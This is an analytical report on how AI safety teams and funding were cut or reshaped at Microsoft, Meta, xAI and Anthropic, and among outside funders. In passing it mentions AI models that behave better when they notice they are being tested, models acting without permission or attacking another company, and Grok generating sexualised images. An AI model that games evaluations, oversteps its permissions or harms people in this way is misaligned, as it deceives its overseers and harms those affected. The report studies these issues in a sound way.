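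The closure was part of the 10,000 job cuts Microsoft announced in January. Microsoft blamed the cuts on the economic downturn and "changing customer priorities", according to IBTimes' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* (2023). In a statement quoted in Meyer's *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), the company praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its overall investment in responsible AI was increasing.

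The downturn does not explain much, because seven salaries are a tiny part of 10,000. Staff instead blamed pressure from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (Mackie, 2023), which cites Platformer's report. That pressure fits the October reorganisation better than the January layoffs, since the reorganisation saved few salaries but freed about 20 people for other work. People who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses, though. Microsoft's claim of rising investment could also be true, because a company can hire more people to write and enforce rules while closing the group that helped designers apply them.

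### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, a year after closing its responsible innovation group. It had formed the Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems in its AI, such as training data that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Models trained mostly on examples of one group of people tend to make more mistakes about everyone else.

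When Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, most members moved to the generative AI group, which the company had set up that February to build products, and the rest joined its AI infrastructure division, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. The number of people involved is unclear. Meta said the former team members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company and that it was still investing in safe development.

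Microsoft had cited the economy, but Meta's reported reason was a change of strategy, as it wanted more resources for generative AI. Moving fairness specialists into the group that builds the chatbots could have made them more useful, as Google argued when it moved its own Responsible AI teams into DeepMind five months later. But the specialists now worked for managers whose main task was to ship products and who could give them other work without announcing it.

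Meta reorganised its AI staff again in May 2025, splitting one large organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development. No executives left and Meta cut no jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research unit, stayed separate, except for one team working on multimedia. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, wrote in a memo that the new structure should give each organisation "more ownership" and minimise its dependence on other teams.

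Cox was writing about how product teams work together, not safety, but a safety review is also a dependency because one team has to wait for another's approval. A company that sets out to remove dependencies will be tempted to remove safety reviews too, or to let each product team review its own work. Axios noted that Meta had reorganized its AI teams in 2023 with a similar goal of moving faster. Meta broke up Responsible AI the same year.

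Breaking up a team also makes later losses much harder to see. If Meta still had its Responsible AI team, outsiders could ask after any round of layoffs how many of its members the company had dismissed. Now that the team is gone, a laid-off fairness specialist counts as an infrastructure engineer.

### xAI's safety staff

Estimates of xAI's safety staff come mostly from former employees, many of them anonymous. The fullest account is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, who interviewed more than half a dozen former staff of xAI and of X, Musk's social network. Two people told them that xAI's AI safety team, which was supposed to stop users from doing things like building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. Olson's 2026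 headcount for xAI is also two or three, but may repeat the same estimate.

A safety team of two or three people loses half or a third of its staff when one person resigns. It also depends heavily on the few managers above it. At xAI, a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving.

X had its own safety teams, which dealt with illegal and abusive content. They repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but they struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. When Musk bought X in 2022, it had more than 100 engineers building systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. That number had fallen below 20 when X laid off half of those who remained, according to Wayt, in *The Twins Pushing Elon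 Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*. Musk wanted to replace much of X's engineering with xAI's technology.

xAI's strategy shifted toward making its chatbot, Grok, more popular. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok. The company released flirtatious AI companions and told its data labelers that they could work on sexual content, which it had previously advised them to skip. In December it built its image editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person.

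The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that the company fixed any such bug at once. The looser rules had helped increase Grok's downloads, which Musk was tracking. Daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and the app climbed into the top ten of Apple's free apps.

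This was a failure of content safety. A bigger team testing whether Grok would help with cyberweapons would probably not have prevented it, although the lack of a safety leader can affect both kinds of work. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff. At least some of the hiring was for content work, including a job building models that detect abuse, spam and threats to children.

### What former employees said and how Musk answered

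Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety at xAI, left on 10 February 2026. By then, half of the company's 12 founders had left, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a senior position, sued the company and its new owner, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to test its models for safety but that Ba ignored those instructions, then fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The allegations are untested, and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal published as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that focuses on the dangers of AI.

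Two former employees who spoke anonymously to Hayden Field of The Verge blamed Musk (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). One said that xAI had let its safety team go and that almost no safety review remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," this person said. The other said that engineers released changes straight to users, for a long time without any human review, and that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense".

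These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The first of Field's sources cited the loss of the safety team to explain Grok's turn towards sexual material, and the complaint about censorship concerns content rules. Kim's lawsuit covers subjects from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction. Musk could have wanted both safety tests related to weapons and fewer limits on what Grok would say or draw. If so, the small team that worked on weapons was unprotected because the executive above it did not carry out Musk's wishes.

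Musk replied on X to Field's quotations, writing that "everyone's job is safety" and that a safety department with no power would only reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answered that both companies have them, including a flight safety team at SpaceX. Mowshowitz agreed that everyone should be responsible for safety but did not think this removed the need for a dedicated team.

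Musk has a point about departments that exist for show, and the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute shows that a well-known team can have little power. But his alternative needs staff who know what to check and whom to tell. Reports of unreviewed releases, and of X's safety staff not knowing which xAI team to call, suggest that many people at xAI lacked this knowledge in 2025.

### xAI inside SpaceX

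SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in early February 2026. Days later Musk reorganised xAI into four areas, covering the Grok chatbot, coding, image and video generation, and software agents. None was for safety, but a plan of product areas can easily leave out support staff, so the missing safety division is weaker evidence than the testimony. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He said some people had left because of a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

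xAI's merger with SpaceX did not give anyone new the power to protect safety staff. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed for its stock market listing, Musk elects a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes in one class of shares. The company also planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Ordinary shareholders could object to cuts in safety work but could not replace the board over them.

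The merger made xAI disclose more. SpaceX told investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, but still offered them. It also warned of exposure to AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's IPO filing left out Musk's March statement about rebuilding xAI.

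In July, Musk proposed that rival labs review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Outside reviewers would not depend on Musk for their jobs, but like Google's testers, they would still depend on the developers for timely access to the model.

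Work on misuse had continued in some form. According to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), SpaceX said at the model's release in September that Grok 4.7 had set records on two benchmarks for blocking dangerous requests, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. People must have built those safeguards, but the scores don't show how many or whom they report to. Refusing dangerous requests is also only part of the problem, because a model that refuses every such request can still act without permission while carrying out a task.

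Musk said in October that the AI unit would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that the unit laid off about 60 people in November, most of the team for the Grok image and video tool behind the January scandal. Product staff are evidently exposed to sudden cuts too. If the people who maintained the tool's filters were among the 60, the layoffs reduced safety work even though they did not affect a safety team.

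### How the three compare

| | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | Closed the ethics and society team, March 2023 | Broke up the Responsible AI team, November 2023 | Lost three senior safety leaders, December 2025, and Ba, February 2026 |
| People | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Unknown | Two or three on AI safety for most of 2025 |
| Kind of harm | Harm from products | Unfairness and other faults in products | Catastrophic misuse, with separate staff for content |
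| Reason given | Downturn and changing customer priorities | More resources for generative AI | Faster execution; safety is "everyone's job" |
| Change of strategy | Rush to sell OpenAI's models | Building generative AI products | Drive for more Grok users, then the SpaceX merger |
| What was left | Office of Responsible AI | Former members inside other AI teams | New safety hiring in early 2026; misuse safeguards in Grok 4.7 |

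The number of people who lose their jobs is a poor guide to the damage to a company's safety work. Microsoft's layoffs removed about seven specialists, but they did only a small part of its work on responsible AI, and the company could close one team and still have an office that wrote rules. Meta still employed many of the people it had moved. xAI may have lost fewer people than Microsoft, but its safety team was so small that a few departures could remove most of the company's safety expertise.

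Competition for chips played no visible part in any of the three cases, as with OpenAI's advisory teams. All three companies were under pressure to move quickly, and Microsoft and Meta responded mainly by moving people to other work. The evidence is strongest for Microsoft and Meta, which did not deny the closures, and weakest for xAI, the only company of the three where the affected staff were meant to prevent a catastrophe.

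## Anthropic's safety priorities, policy changes and compute share

Anthropic is not publicly known to have closed a safety team. Its founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it over safety, and Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to recruit. Its safety work has still shifted with the company's strategy, with changes to company rules, the goals of one well-known research team and the division of compute.

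Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's founding idea a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would adopt careful practices and competitors would copy them to avoid losing staff, customers or good press. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's leaders can therefore sincerely argue that a safety rule that slows the company down is bad for safety.

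### The 6% figure

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%. The two figures may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

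The total is research and development compute, which leaves out the chips that answer customers' questions, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used the company's stock market filing to estimate that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38% of its compute spending. If research and development took 70% of the whole, safety work took about 4%. (The 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023 was a share of yet another total.)

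Four per cent of Anthropic's compute is still a large amount. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the 70% assumption is right and the July week was typical, safety work was using compute at a rate of about $1.7 billion a year, nearly four times what the entire company spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023.

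*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. Any such method has to sort computing jobs into safety work and everything else. Gan points out that this is hard, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Suppose that, out of every 100 hours of chip time, a lab spends three on studying how models go wrong, three on tests before release and four on training a model to refuse harmful requests, which also makes it a better product. The lab could report 3%, 6% or 10% for the same work, depending on which of these it counts as safety. Monitors that watch a model while customers use it are also hard to classify, because they are a safety measure but probably fall outside research and development.

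One week is also a small sample. In its stock market filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The amount that goes to research, and therefore safety's share of it, can change from week to week even if safety work does not. A safety effort that always used 600 chips would have a 6% share in a week when research had 10,000 chips, and a 10% share if research dropped to 6,000 after a big training run ended. Wheatley writes that measuring compute lets Anthropic see how developers' priorities change over time, but a figure for one week cannot show such changes.

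Anthropic's safety researchers draw on a common pool of compute, and the company stated in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so they compete for chips much as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's September report discussed reserving compute for safety work as one possible way to slow AI development. The share it published covers one week in July and does not reserve any compute for that work.

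Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check figures like these. Amodei writes that it has begun working with such evaluators. They may not be able to publish all they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose compute accounts that outsiders audit.

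A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a lab is neglecting safety, because much safety research needs far less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher can study why a finished model lies by running it and examining its internal activity, without training a new one. This argument weakens as AI agents take over more of the research, because the amount of work agents do depends on how much compute they get rather than on how many people a lab hires. Safety researchers with few chips will then fall behind colleagues with many.

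Gan's model accounts for both points. It starts with a lab that spends 5% of its total compute on safety, slightly more than the 4% estimated above. Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, since ½ × (√2 − 1) is roughly 0.21.

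Extra safety compute still reduces risk in the model. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received while the most powerful AI is being developed, and the lab uses more of the extra compute early, the probability that people lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present either number as an estimate of the real risk. But the model shows that low returns to compute are a poor reason to keep the safety share low when the danger is large.

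### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was less direct, stating that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

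A rule like this gives safety staff bargaining power. If a lab may not train its next model until certain safeguards work, the people building the safeguards can ask for more chips and engineers, and a manager who refuses delays the model. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such rule when leaders turned down its requests for compute.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which no longer contains the commitment to pause. Semafor described the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and the new approach as more flexible. The first section of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry. Later sections set out a Frontier Safety Roadmap and rules for Risk Reports, including how the company selects external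 reviewers, what access they get and what it may redact. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Under the new policy, safety staff can embarrass the company by describing a problem in a report that outsiders may read, but they can no longer point to a rule that stops training until the problem is fixed. Safety researchers may not have lost any jobs or chips because of the change, but it weakened their position in any later argument over resources.

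Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. An executive was blunter, telling TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". On this view, a pause by Anthropic alone would leave the most powerful models to less careful companies and make nobody safer.

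Critics answered that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

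Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. This objection is the most damaging because it follows from Amodei's own theory. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they can also copy its retreats. Lawmakers can too, since policies of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

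The old promise was probably weaker than it looked, because it was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it, as it did in February. If a company expects to break a promise under pressure, withdrawing it in advance is arguably more honest. But Anthropic withdrew this one as competition was intensifying, which is when safety staff most need a fixed rule.

The company has also been changing the policy more often. It issued four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between then and 8 July, according to the changelog in the July edition. Frequent changes can mean a company is learning quickly, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions. But frequent changes also make it harder for safety researchers or outsiders to hold the company to any particular sentence.

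Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise now depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check against a published threshold.

### The interpretability team's new goal

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Anthropic's team was known for its ambitious aim of explaining a network's workings completely. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while the team was making better progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already used these tools as the basis for some of its product monitors, though the team did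 not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

There is good evidence for a scientific explanation. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has different commercial plans from Anthropic, had already made a similar turn. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure progress. They choose proxy tasks, which are measurable and stand in for a safety problem, and test whether a method helps.

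The main example in the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* came from Lindsey's group. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Lindsey's group steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against this by altering its internal activity, which did not require a full explanation of the network. Anthropic's team was therefore doing practical work well before December 2026, and the announcement made official a change already under way.

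Difficulty could explain dropping the original goal, but not why its replacement has to pay off within 18 months. Strategy could explain the deadline, because a company that expects AI to do most AI research soon has reason to want safety tools by then. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's stock market filing presented using AI to build better AI as its core business plan and warned that the company would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this. The filing came out five weeks before the interpretability announcement. Monitors are also useful to a company that sells AI agents, whereas a complete theory of neural networks might help its competitors just as much.

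Both explanations are probably right. The scientific results explain the direction of the change, and Anthropic's forecast explains the time limit. If that forecast is correct, the new goal makes sense even on safety grounds, because a full explanation in ten years would come too late.

The drawback is that fewer people may be working on the older goal of completely explaining a model, now that two of the best-known teams in the field have moved away from it. A complete explanation would in principle reveal any hidden aim, while a monitor can miss a danger that its designers did not anticipate.

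### The November delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported the news that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the alignment of its models and the security of the files that contain them, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

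This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, such as OpenAI's slowdown in August after its models had attacked another company. OpenAI had little choice but to act, whereas Anthropic acted without that pressure, in the month it became a listed company. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which now looks too pessimistic.

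Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new, significantly stronger model in capability research. The wait is meant to interrupt a loop in which each model helps build the next one faster. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of these steps. In the model, the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January benefits from that work. In Gan's model, by comparison, a lab that halves the compute it uses for capability research throughout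 an 18-month sprint finishes about four months late.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are medians of wide ranges.

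Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a long time in a contest for customers, where a rival can release a better product in the meantime, but almost nothing on the path to dangerous AI. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment before training began, which neither measure captures, and its value depends on what they finish by January.

Whether six weeks of extra preparation is worth having also depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small, and on his view the six weeks are worth having. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful choices can do this. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and that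 the world should pause AI research as soon as possible.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day before the announcement, CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will be able to show much restraint later. CA23 describes the company's real strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead over competitors to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, but credits Anthropic with models that are less misaligned than OpenAI's and with probably having improved some competitors' safety practices.

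The November essay also included a change that got less attention but may matter more to safety staff. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. This shift favours safety, but like the cuts at other companies, it was a decision by leaders, who could move the researchers back just as easily.

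Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune in September that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies were still not using the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

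### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can compel

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct say over how many chips or researchers go to safety work, although it elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and is the obvious candidate to make such decisions last.

Suppose Anthropic's executives cut the safety share of research compute from 6% to 3%. The trustees would first have to find out, which is easier if the company measures the share regularly. They could then press the directors to object. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace enough of them to form a new majority, and the new board could order the chief executive to restore the compute or appoint someone who would. The safety team would probably wait many months to get its compute back. By then, the experiments it had missed might no longer be useful, since a six-week delay is considered substantial in this field.

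The trustees would also need to be confident of winning, since the founders and employees together can overrule them. Many employees own shares, though some joined because of the company's reputation for safety and might side with the trustees. The threat to replace directors is therefore most credible when staff are divided, or when a cut is so blatant that few would defend it.

A slow loss of priority is much harder for the trustees to prevent. The February policy revision, the interpretability team's new goal and a safety share of compute that gradually falls as the company grows each have a reasonable explanation, and none alone would justify dismissing a board. The Trust did not stop the February revision, and at least one director defended it in public.

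The trustees can do more by choosing directors carefully. A board that cared about safety spending could ask for safety's share of compute every month, set a minimum and require the executives to explain any shortfall. A later board could abolish the minimum, but only by a recorded decision, which is harder than letting the share slip.

If enough founders leave, control of the company passes to the Trust. Mowshowitz doubts that this would do much for safety, because the Trust looks well suited to governing a company in general but not to AI safety in particular. Safety spending would then depend on which directors the trustees had chosen and whether those directors understood what the researchers were asking for.

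## Research paid for from outside: grants, governments and access to models

Externally funded safety research is done outside the frontier labs with money from philanthropists, governments or company grants. These researchers do not lose chips when a product is late, and no chief executive can move them to another team. They still depend on their funders, and on the labs, which own the newest models and choose who may study them. They usually get more warning of a cut than a lab team does, but the worst cut so far came with almost no warning.

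### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was a project of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. The fund supported several causes, including AI safety. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

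FTX failed within days that November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. The fund's team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the business behind the money was legitimate. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

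If the fund had promised a researcher two years' salary and paid six months of it, the researcher now had at best a claim against a bankrupt company for the rest. So did many others, including the customers whose deposits had disappeared. Some grantees had probably hired staff or turned down other jobs because of the promised money.

Grants that had already been paid were also at risk. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can try to recover payments it made in the previous two years, known as clawbacks, if it was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. Donors get nothing of similar value for a grant, and the fund was only nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. Readers were already worrying about clawbacks in the comments on Beckstead's *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (2022), in which the team said it was looking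 for ways to help grantees in a personal capacity. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a project, decided to return a $1.25 million grant.

The grantees were worse off in this respect than any of the lab teams. OpenAI gave the Superalignment team much less compute than the team expected, but never asked it to pay for the chips it had used.

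### One large donor

After FTX failed, the field relied even more on its largest remaining philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another leading donor, relies mostly on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It recommended about $34 million that year across all its causes, less than Open Philanthropy offered in that one call.

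Those figures are more than a year old, and they do not give Coefficient Giving's share of all safety funding, including money from governments, companies and smaller donors. But they suggest that a nonprofit would struggle to replace a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Under its new name, the organisation also wants to manage other donors' money. That would make it less reliant on one couple's wealth, though the same staff would choose the grants.

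A donor can change its strategy without running out of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, withdrew from several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Grantees in those areas had done nothing wrong and could not appeal. The withdrawal resembles what happened to OpenAI's advisory teams much more than the FTX collapse does, except that a grantee normally keeps the money until the grant runs out.

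Suppose a nonprofit that studies AI models costs $2 million a year to run. One donor provides 80% of that, several small donors provide the rest, and the nonprofit has $1.5 million in reserve, or nine months of costs. If the main donor stops paying, the nonprofit still receives $400,000 a year. Its reserves then have to cover about $133,000 a month, so they last just over 11 months.

| What happens | Monthly gap | How long the nonprofit can keep going |
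|---|---|---|
| The donor stops at once and the nonprofit changes nothing | $133,000 | 11 months |
| The donor gives a year's notice | None for a year, then $133,000 | 23 months |
| The donor stops at once and the nonprofit cuts its costs by a third after three months | $133,000, then $78,000 | 17 months |
| The donor had provided only 40% of the income, and stops at once | $67,000 | 22 months |
| The donor goes bankrupt and its estate demands back the last year's $1.6 million | $133,000, plus the claim | The claim is larger than the reserves |

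By comparison, the head of research at a lab could end the project of a team with the same yearly costs and move its members to other teams within a week. Nobody would miss a salary payment. But the team would have no reserves, because its chips and posts always belonged to the company, and it could appeal only to the executives who made the decision or their superiors. Anyone who resigned in protest would have to leave the code, data and unpublished results behind.

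The nonprofit's director has most of a year to approach other donors, cut costs, merge with another group or persuade a university to take on the staff. The nonprofit owns its results and can publish them even while it is closing. The research therefore has a better chance of surviving than it would in a lab, but the nonprofit's researchers may end up unemployed, a risk the lab's researchers do not face.

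Eleven months may be less time than it sounds. A donor can take several months to decide on an application, and a director who spends the first six months hoping the old donor will come back has only five left. Staff who can most easily find other jobs, often at the labs, tend to leave first. After FTX failed, many groups sought replacement money from the same few donors at the same time. A nonprofit can prepare by finding more donors, where they exist, because halving its reliance on the main one doubles the time it has if that donor leaves.

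### Governments

Government money depends more on elections and ministers than on one person's fortune. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research around the world. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund holds more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and industry backers. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, and may also get compute and expert support.

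OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, so more than £21 million would have remained without it. Having several backers protects grantees against the loss of any one of them, a protection the Future Fund's grantees lacked. But all the money goes through one institute, so a minister who lost interest in alignment could probably end the programme, and grantees would find out when no new round opened.

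The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to be industry's main point of contact in the government, agree on voluntary tests with companies, and evaluate threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

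Some of the institute's work on dangerous abilities carried on, but under a mandate that put innovation and national security ahead of safety in general. The same can happen to a safety team inside a company, which may keep its staff and tests while its purpose changes. The institute had more warning than an internal team would, because the change came seven months after a presidential election whose winner had promised to reverse the outgoing government's AI policy.

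A new name alone is not much evidence. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still launched the Alignment Project five months later.

### Work that outsiders can and cannot do

OpenAI explained its grant by saying that labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are better placed to test different assumptions and pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans. It added that this outside work would matter most if today's main methods failed on more advanced systems. The Alignment Project supports research in subjects including computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

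At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the Alignment Project fund is worth about $36 million. If Anthropic's safety work uses about $1.7 billion of compute a year, the fund would pay for about eight days of it, and the largest typical grant for about seven hours. This gap matters much less to a mathematician who needs little more than a salary than to a researcher who wants to train models to deceive and then try to detect the deception.

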